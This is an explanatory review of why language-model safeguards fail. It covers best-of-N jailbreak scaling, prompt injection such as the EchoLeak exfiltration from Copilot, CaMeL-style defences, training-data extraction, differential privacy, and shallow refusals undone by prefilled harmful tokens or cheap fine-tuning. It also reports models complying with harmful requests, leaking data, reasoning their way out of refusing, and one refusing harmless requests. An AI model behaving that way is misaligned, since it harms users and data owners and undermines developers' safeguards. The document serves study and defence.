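By 2026 researchers were using these regularities to estimate risk without running thousands of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a curve to the spread of difficulty across requests. On their model, if an attack fails on 60% of requests after 100 tries and the exponent is 0.3, it will fail on 60% × 10^−0.3, or about 30%, after 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 to within 1.7 percentage points on average, whereas a simpler method was off by 12 points. They also found that single-try tests can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

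*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In its statistical model, the exponent rises slowly as the number of tries grows, so the share of requests that still fail shrinks faster than a fixed exponent predicts. The model extrapolated well from 100 tries to 10,000, but the tests used five small open language models. They also mostly involved adding random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider using a commercial product cannot do.

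Nguyen and colleagues sampled Llama 2's answers to each request repeatedly and, from an informal review, estimated that about 42% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. They hypothesize that training had only made the harmful answers improbable, as the statistical account predicts.

An attacker can make many tries only if nobody stops them. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after 20 tries, that chance falls to 2%. Providers can't impose this limit when the model's weights are published, because the attacker can run the model without an account.

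### Instructions and data in one stream

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. An assistant that reads email or web pages puts their text into the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C says he thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection was. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate place for data, since in his words "there is only ever 'next token'". He advises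 treating the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, limiting what it can do, and keeping it out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Chat products use special markers to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and which text came from a tool such as a web browser. But these markers are tokens in the same stream as the text they label, and the model learned from examples to give text after one marker more authority than text after another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not "a hard security boundary".

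In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the convention holds inside models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's activations. Because the text was the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied it to a short conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed the markers. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with no markers and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. In that last case, the classifier gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being the user's.

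The confusion also predicts which attacks work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data by hiding instructions in what it read. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the model's activations showed the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time when they showed the most. This is unusually direct evidence for the statistical account. The model learned the boundary between instructions and data from examples in which style and label nearly always agreed, so an attacker can mislead it by supplying the style without the label.

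Deployed products have leaked data in this way. In 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential material from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files, by sending an employee an email that the employee did not have to click on. When Copilot later read the email, it followed hidden instructions to collect other data it had access to and place that data in a request that left the company automatically. The leaked data came from the model's prompt rather than its weights. Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch prompt injections, but according to *EchoLeak* (2025), the email got past it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it on its own servers, and reported no known attack on customers.

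The fix removed that route but left the underlying weakness. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described another chain of flaws that let Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft had patched those flaws too. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, known together as ReLeak.

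### Permissions in ordinary code

If a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, a developer can design the system so that it does not rely on the model to do so. David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as a system of two language models and an ordinary program. A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. The program, an interpreter, carries out the plan step by step, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of written permissions before every action.

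Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to the accountant mentioned in an email thread. The privileged model writes a plan to find the address, fetch the budget and send it. It isn't given the thread, so nothing in the thread can change the plan. The quarantined model reads the thread, and an attacker's text there may well cause it to return the attacker's address. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted email. If the permissions allow budgets to go only to addresses in the company directory, the interpreter blocks the message regardless of how persuasive the attacker's text was.

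*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that the CaMeL design stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds it much more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or remind the model of its task, with a modest loss of usefulness. A cruder barrier, such as a list of programs the assistant may use, gives weaker protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the list includes email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send secrets out in a plausible message.

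The protection depends on how good the permissions are, and somebody has to write them for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans are in a restricted form of Python, a language whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will flow. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises the permissions because they are checked against each action as it comes, not against the sequence it belongs to. The quarantined model can still pass on a false summary, which a user may believe even if the interpreter blocks every forbidden action.

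CaMeL shows that a system can be much more secure than the model inside it, so the limit described by the statistical account applies to models but not to every system built from them. The method works because prompt injections usually cause harm through actions, and ordinary code can check details such as a recipient or a file name. In a jailbreak, the harm is in the text of the answer. A list of permissions can't determine whether a paragraph of chemistry would help a poisoner, so developers leave that judgement to a classifier, which is another model trained on examples.

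## Why fitting text leads models to memorise it

Pretraining rewards accurate next-token predictions, so a model that has memorised a passage gets the best possible score on it. Training programs usually measure the error on a token as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A 50-token passage therefore has a total error of 50 bits if the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, and less than one bit if it gives each a probability of 0.99. The calculation is the same whether the model improves by learning grammar or by storing somebody's phone number.

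Theoretical work from around 2020 suggests that even a better training method often can't keep the general patterns in its training text and drop the rest without losing accuracy on new text. This is surprising because developers want models to predict new text well, and a stored phone number seems useless for that.

### The long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the fact that most real datasets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that each appear rarely. He counts an example's label as memorised if a model trained with the example predicts the label correctly but a model trained without the example probably doesn't.

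Suppose a learner is trained on 1,000 labelled photographs to name bird species, and can't name a species it has never seen. Half of all bird photographs show common species. Another 40% show one of 400 uncommon species, each of which appears in 1 in 1,000 photographs. The remaining 10% show one of 100,000 very rare species, each of which appears in one in a million.

On average, about 147 of the uncommon species and 100 of the very rare ones will appear in the training set exactly once. If the learner discards these single examples, it will fail on the 147 uncommon species and lose 147 × 0.1%, or 14.7 percentage points, of accuracy on new photographs. Memorising the 100 very rare species adds only 0.01 points in total. But the learner cannot distinguish the two groups, so it has to memorise all 247 species to gain the 14.7 points.

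Feldman proves a general version of this:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the average chance that a new example is of the same kind as a given one-off. In the bird example τ is about 0.0006. Feldman also works out a standard long-tailed case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common labels, a learner that does not fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%.

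Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved a similar result for whole examples, which contain much more information than labels. They used a simplified form of next-token prediction in which each of many sources has its own hidden string of random bits. For a typical source, the learner sees one copy of the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point. It is later given another beginning from the same source and has to predict the next bit. Any bit might be the one it needs, so it has to keep nearly all of them. If the strings are 1,000 bits long and the copies contain no errors, the average copy has about 500 bits, and a learner within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy must retain at least 430 of them.

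If the copies contain errors, the wrong bits can't be identified from a single copy, so the learner has to store them too, even though they are of no use for prediction. Brown and colleagues also trained small classifiers on a related task and, by querying them, recovered over 97% of the bits in the one-off examples. They point out that these examples, unique records from small groups, are the most likely to be sensitive.

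Both proofs need data to be scarce relative to the number of kinds, because with enough examples of every kind, none would appear only once. Brown and colleagues also treat the sources as independent, whereas in real language one subject reveals a lot about another. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. The proofs give a strong reason for a language model to retain rare facts but a weaker one for it to retain paragraphs word for word, since it could retain a minor poet's birthplace without the sentence that reported it.

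### How prediction becomes extraction

If the probability per token drops from 0.99 to 0.90, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage in one try falls from about 60% to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. That looks safe until someone repeats the request. If a single try succeeds with probability *q*, the number of tries needed for a chance *p* of at least one success is

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

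For the passage at 0.90 per token, about 135 tries give an even chance of producing it at least once, and about 890 give a 99% chance. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) turned this formula into a measure of risk in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Model developers had mostly reported a simpler test, which gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it reproduces the rest when it always picks the most likely next token.

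That test can miss passages the model has memorised. In one example, Pythia 12B, an open research model, predicted the first 36 tokens of a continuation correctly but ranked the correct next token second. When it took the top-ranked token instead, it never returned to the passage, but with random sampling it produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time. On 10,000 emails from the training data, the simple test extracted 1.3% from the smaller Pythia 2.8B, while Hayes and colleagues extracted up to 9.04% with repeated sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 prevents an attacker from extracting more passages by sampling repeatedly, but it also makes a model appear to have memorised less than it has.

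With enough tries, a model might also produce a passage by chance. To check this, Hayes and colleagues tested emails that were not in the training data. They found that 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the others had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced within 500,000 tries. Coincidental matches are rare at fifty tokens but not at ten. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B, another open model, reproduced ten-token endings from Wikipedia text outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from text it had trained on. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation in such a test is therefore due to predictable prose.

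### What researchers have measured

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports the first extraction of training data from a large language model, which took a lot of manual work. The researchers generated text from GPT-2, selected candidates and checked them by hand. They identified only about 600 memorised examples from 40 gigabytes of training text.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, suspected that the search had missed most of the memorised text. They prompted models with the beginnings of passages from the models' training data and counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. By this test, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), had memorised at least 1% of its 825-gigabyte training set.

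Carlini and colleagues could extract a larger share of the sampled training text when the model was larger, the text was repeated more often, or the prompt was longer. Within one family of models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share by 19 percentage points. Models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the training data, but did so far more often when it occurred hundreds of times. With the largest model, lengthening the prompt from 50 tokens to 450 raised the share from 33% to 65%. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so only the trends, not these percentages, apply to a whole corpus. To check that larger models were not just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for a model of similar size that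 had trained on the text.

More recent work on 3-billion-parameter models, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), again found that extraction rises with repetition, with diminishing returns.

An attacker can extract some memorised texts without already having 450 tokens of them to use as a prompt. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models and found that most models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract nearly the whole book, with no randomness involved.

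### How much a model can hold

A model's weights can store only a limited amount of information about its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured that limit by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so if a model predicts its training text better than chance, it must have stored information about it. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits of information, which gives 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. If a compression program could use the trained model's probabilities to encode a sequence in 204 bits, the model must hold the other 500.

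Morris and colleagues added up these bits over the whole dataset and kept enlarging it until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over that many tokens, 252 billion bits is 0.017 bits per token. Suppose that storing ordinary prose word for word takes 4 bits per token, after allowing for what a good model can predict. The 70-billion-parameter model would then have room for 63 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the corpus, even if it stored nothing else.

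This estimate is rough because it extrapolates by a factor of 3,500 from the random-token test, whose models had at most 20 million parameters. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a capacity test modelled on the same work, which would reduce the 31.5 gigabytes to 7 and the share to about 0.1%. Lemley and Cooper cite earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but these were averages for particular models, datasets and extraction methods.

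On any of these figures, a large model can't hold its whole corpus, but it can still contain whole books. On the same assumption, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up 50 kilobytes, so 31.5 gigabytes would hold about 600,000 of them. Capacity limits how much a model can memorise in total, and repetition strongly influences which texts it memorises. This is consistent with most models having memorised few books while one has memorised *Harry Potter*.

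Morris et al. also trained models on real web text after removing every duplicate. As the dataset grew, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it matched the share for passages the model had never seen. They conclude that every successful extraction at that point was a good prediction. This limits the long-tail argument, because Feldman and Brown et al. describe what the most accurate learner would have to keep, and a model with far more data than capacity can't keep all of it. In practice, an ordinary passage that occurs once is fairly safe from word-for-word extraction, although one can learn little about the exceptions from the average.

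### Removing duplicates

Safety training comes too late to prevent memorisation, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that it does not eliminate it either. Developers can instead intervene before or during pretraining. Repeated text is the easiest to extract, so the obvious step is to remove the duplicates from the training data.

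Deduplication reduces extraction, but Carlini and colleagues still found some memorisation of text with only a few copies. Removing exact duplicates also leaves near-copies in place, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that models can piece a passage together from versions that overlap only partly. A famous paragraph, for example, may survive in reviews, essays and slightly different editions.

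*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) tested how well deduplication protects against a more persistent attacker. It compared Pythia models trained on the original data with models trained on a deduplicated version. The attacker combined results from prompts of different lengths, models of different sizes and versions saved at different points in training. This extracted much more than any single attempt, because a small model sometimes reproduced a passage that a larger one did not. Deduplication lowered the extraction rate, but combining attempts still raised it substantially.

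Personal details leaked in the same way. Of 2,000 items such as names and contact details from the original training data, the attack extracted at most 22% from any single model, and 33% by combining versions from different stages of training. Most companies do not release dozens of intermediate versions, but many release several sizes and regular updates, probably trained on overlapping data. The attacker in these tests already had the text leading up to each passage, so the rates are closer to what an auditor would measure than to what a stranger would obtain.

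Another proposal, "memorization sinks", is meant to control where a model stores what it memorises, rather than to prevent memorisation. During training, each sequence activates its own set of neurons, so that its details collect there and developers can remove them later. *Beyond the Black Box* describes this as a new way to limit the harm. Neither this method nor deduplication guarantees that any particular passage is safe.

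### A mathematical limit on the leak

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one example hardly changes the chances of ending up with any given kind of model. In symbols, a method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

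Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Let *S* be the set of models that recite a certain phone number in reply to a certain prompt. Suppose training without the page that contains the number would produce such a model one time in a million. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so training with the page can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The limit applies to every prompt, including those nobody has thought of yet, and to attackers who have the weights. It follows from how the developer trained the model, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to interpret the weights.

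Ordinary training calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Private training first shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no example can have a large effect, and then adds random noise to hide the effect that remains. Larger batches dilute the noise. Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in the blog post *VaultGemma* that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual.

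VaultGemma is a Google model with 1 billion parameters and was, at its release, the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training it for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each. The privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 and applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. To test for memorisation, they prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found none, even when they counted copies that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some memorisation.

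Repetition weakens this guarantee too. Google's data preparation could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Protection for a group of examples weakens exponentially with the group's size, so for seven copies the factor of 7.4 (e^2) becomes e^14, or about 1.2 million. In theory, a one-in-a-million chance could become a certainty. The test suggests that the real leak is far smaller, but the proof no longer rules out a large one. Deduplication and differential privacy therefore work best together.

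### The cost in ability

VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. The scores were closer on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, at 51.8% and 71.3%. Sinha and McKenna rated VaultGemma about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, but the long-tail argument predicts a heavy loss on trivia, since many of the answers are facts that few documents mention.

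VaultGemma, the private model, filled in what it had not learned with false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. An old GPT-2 model did about as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles were all written after GPT-2's training ended.

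In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even when it saw them 60 times per pass. VaultGemma has a stricter ε and still knows some facts, so that threshold can't apply to all private models. Its huge batches hide individual examples with much less damage to learning than is possible on a small dataset.

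No larger model appears to have been pretrained in this way by late 2026. Google's library for private training, described in *JAX-Privacy* (2026), has handled models with several billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still presented VaultGemma as the proof that the method works at scale, and concentrated on companies that fine-tune models on their own confidential data. Private fine-tuning protects that data but, as the VaultGemma report warns, it does not protect text the model has already memorised in pretraining.

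## The view that safety training teaches the wrong thing

On the statistical account, safety training can never fully succeed. A more hopeful view is that present methods reward the wrong thing. On this view, models learn to refuse certain requests in certain forms, but not a rule about harm that would cover the same requests in other forms. If so, better training could prevent many jailbreaks, even if nobody learns to interpret the weights.

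### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be trained to do what customers ask and never to reveal how a detective novel ends. If a customer asks for a full summary of every chapter, any reply will go against part of that training, and the wording of the request may decide which part prevails.

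The conflict comes partly from the training objective. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, it penalised the model for drifting from its pretrained version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. So even safety training balanced refusals against other goals. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not remove this conflict.

In mismatched generalisation, a model's abilities cover more kinds of input than its safety training did. Suppose every refusal in the bookshop's training examples is in English, but the chatbot learned Welsh during pretraining. If a customer asks in Welsh who the murderer is, the chatbot can answer, and it may do so because nothing in its safety training resembles the question.

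Wei and colleagues designed attacks around these two ideas and tested them, along with jailbreaks from the internet, on three models of the time. One test used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety evaluations. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of these requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. The best single attack raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. A reply counted as a success if it was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

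Those models are long out of date, but some of the details still matter. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, and it even refused a harmless request phrased the same way. Other attacks still worked on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in a common text encoding. GPT-4 could understand them, which made it vulnerable in a new way, and it complied with about a third.

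Part of the evidence for competing objectives comes from an attack that set style rules to make an ordinary refusal hard to write. It worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. They could not test mismatched generalisation as directly, because the companies had not published their safety training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failures a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail remain insufficiently understood.

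### Refusals a few tokens deep

A more specific fault appeared when researchers compared models with and without safety training, one token at a time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. They gave a safety-trained model and its pretrained counterpart the request and the first part of the harmful answer, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the next token. They measured the difference at each position with a quantity called KL divergence,

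KL = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln[*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, *p* is the safety-trained model's probability and *q* is the pretrained model's.

Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the pretrained model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.2. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model might give the two most likely continuations probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while the pretrained model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence is then about 0.005, so the models behave almost identically.

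In both Llama 2 and Gemma, Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had changed how the models began an answer but had little effect on how they continued a harmful one.

Two further tests support this reading. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with a short refusal phrase. It had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually keep refusing. The safety-trained version almost never gave a harmful answer when asked plainly, but it did so 42.1% of the time when its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it began with the first 40.

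Training methods give models little reason to learn much beyond opening with a refusal. Making the first token of a harmful answer very unlikely is enough to make the whole answer very unlikely. People who write example replies for training don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. When a model learns from feedback, it rarely produces enough of a harmful answer to be penalised if it nearly always opens with a refusal.

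Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training changes the weights. With the usual measure of error, each training example pushes up the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If the pretrained model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If it gives a later token 0.95, because the refusal is already under way, the push is 0.05. They prove that learning concentrates on the early tokens if the later ones are almost certain. In their tests on Llama models, the probabilities of the later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, so the effect was milder than in the extreme case the proof describes.

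To deepen the refusals, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training reply started with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. When they again supplied 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%. In a general test of usefulness, the model's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before this training.

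The fine-tuning also helped against two kinds of attack that were not in the training examples. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for attacks that add text to the request, which a program has optimised to make the model comply, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for attacks that vary the sampling settings. This is good evidence that a repair can carry over to unfamiliar attacks, although both also work by getting the model past its opening refusal.

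Later work suggests that depth is only part of the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal can make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. They argue that models must learn to recover at any point in an answer. Prateek Mittal, who co-led the 2024 research, told O'Regan (*Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, 2025) that deeper training is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

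Researchers were still working on shallow refusals in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Their average score was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the crucial decision early but makes it explicit. The model first records an assessment and a decision, and that decision then governs the answer.

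Measuring depth this way requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which companies do not release for their leading products. The published measurements therefore come mostly from small open models, and they do not show how shallow refusals are in a model such as Claude Fable 5.

### Undoing refusals with a few examples

If refusals depend on a small change to the start of an answer, further training should easily reverse that change. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had already used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, after which the model answered nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less.

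In the 2024 work, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens of its answers changed most. When the researchers repeated the attack with a training method that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens, the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the refusals depended on those first few tokens.

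A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can impose such a constraint, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can also undo the restraint that keeps a model from reproducing books it has memorised.

The problem has since appeared in models that reason at length before answering. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that such models sometimes reasoned their way out of refusing after harmless training in mathematics or programming. Asked to help with a crime, a model would assume that the user had an innocent purpose and then comply.

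### The argument from inner misalignment

A post on the forum LessWrong draws a larger conclusion. "Inner misalignment" means that training rewarded the right behaviour but the system learned to pursue something else, and the difference shows only when conditions change. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that jailbroken models are a case of it. Its target is "alignment by default", the view that capable models readily pick up human values because human writing is full of them. If that were true, the post argues, a rule against helping people do obvious, serious harm should be among the easiest to teach. It rests on four premises:

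1. The model knows that the request is bad.
2. No human rater rewarded it for answering such requests.
3. AI companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks.
4. The model still complies when someone puts the request in an unusual form.

The post infers that the model learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals on familiar prompts and fail on others.

Experiments support the claim that models can detect harm even when they fail to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and examined the activations at those tokens. The further the harmful answer had gone, the more clearly those activations separated it from harmless text. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that drawing several answers to the same jailbreak and keeping the best one made models much safer,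 so the knowledge needed to refuse was often present but unused.

However, a signal that researchers can detect in the activations need not affect what the model writes next. "Knowing" is also the wrong word when a prompt has misled the model about the facts. Many jailbreaks use a false story in which answering would be harmless or even kind, and the model usually has no way to check it.

Surely no rater marked instructions for a nerve agent as a good answer. But raters did reward following instructions and penalise refusals of harmless requests, so competing objectives can lead a model to comply with a harmful request without any hidden goal. Ordinary training also did not show models what to do once a harmful answer had begun. There was hardly any reward in such situations, so the post is wrong to assume that the reward pointed the right way.

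Companies want fewer jailbreaks, but they also want models that answer legitimate questions. Peter Henderson, who also led the research on shallow refusals, described the choice to O'Regan as "a careful balancing act". Companies can also rely on a classifier outside the model. The persistence of jailbreaks shows that nobody has found a complete fix without serious drawbacks, but it doesn't show that training can't teach the rule.

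The last premise is still true, but less so than the post suggests when it describes new models being jailbroken within a couple of days. Testers failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 before its launch, although much of that robustness comes from safeguards outside the model. Astra refused cybersecurity jailbreaks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers also objected in the comments that a well-meaning agent can be deceived. In the novel *Ender's Game*, for example, the hero destroys a planet because his commanders told him the battle was a simulation. Others replied that he doesn't know he is doing harm, whereas a jailbroken model often does. Each description fits some jailbreaks. A false story about the user's circumstances deceives the model, but translating a request into another language doesn't mislead it about what is being asked.

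Another objection, raised by one commenter, is that a language model can play many characters, and only a character can have good or bad aims. On this view, some jailbreaks get a different character to answer without changing the helpful assistant's values. Andreoletti replies that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Developers would need to make the assistant so dominant that hostile users could not replace it. He regards jailbreaks as strong evidence that this is not easy, but weaker evidence that the assistant character itself has the wrong values.

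Some critics reject the inference from successful jailbreaks to inner misalignment. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter* calls prompt injections misuse by clever users and points out that con artists also get people to act against their values. A comment on *Eliciting bad contexts* adds that, with enough optimisation, some input can make any language model produce almost any output. If one such input were enough to show inner misalignment, every model would count as misaligned, whatever its training.

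Jailbreaks show that a simple, heavily rewarded rule has failed to generalise, which is evidence against the most confident forms of alignment by default. They are much weaker evidence that the model has learned a different objective. A model that has learned little more than to begin refusals in familiar situations will fail in unfamiliar ones, even if it isn't pursuing any objective.

### Reasoning about the policy before answering

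If models learn narrow habits because they only see examples, developers can try teaching them the rules directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to do this for the o-series, the company's first models trained to reason at length before answering. It attributed earlier failures to models having to respond instantly and to infer the safety rules from large sets of labelled examples.

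Deliberative alignment works in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model harmful and harmless requests together with the relevant safety policy, and collects reasoning and answers that refer to the policy.
3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the best of these examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided.
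4. It improves the reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the policy scores the answers.

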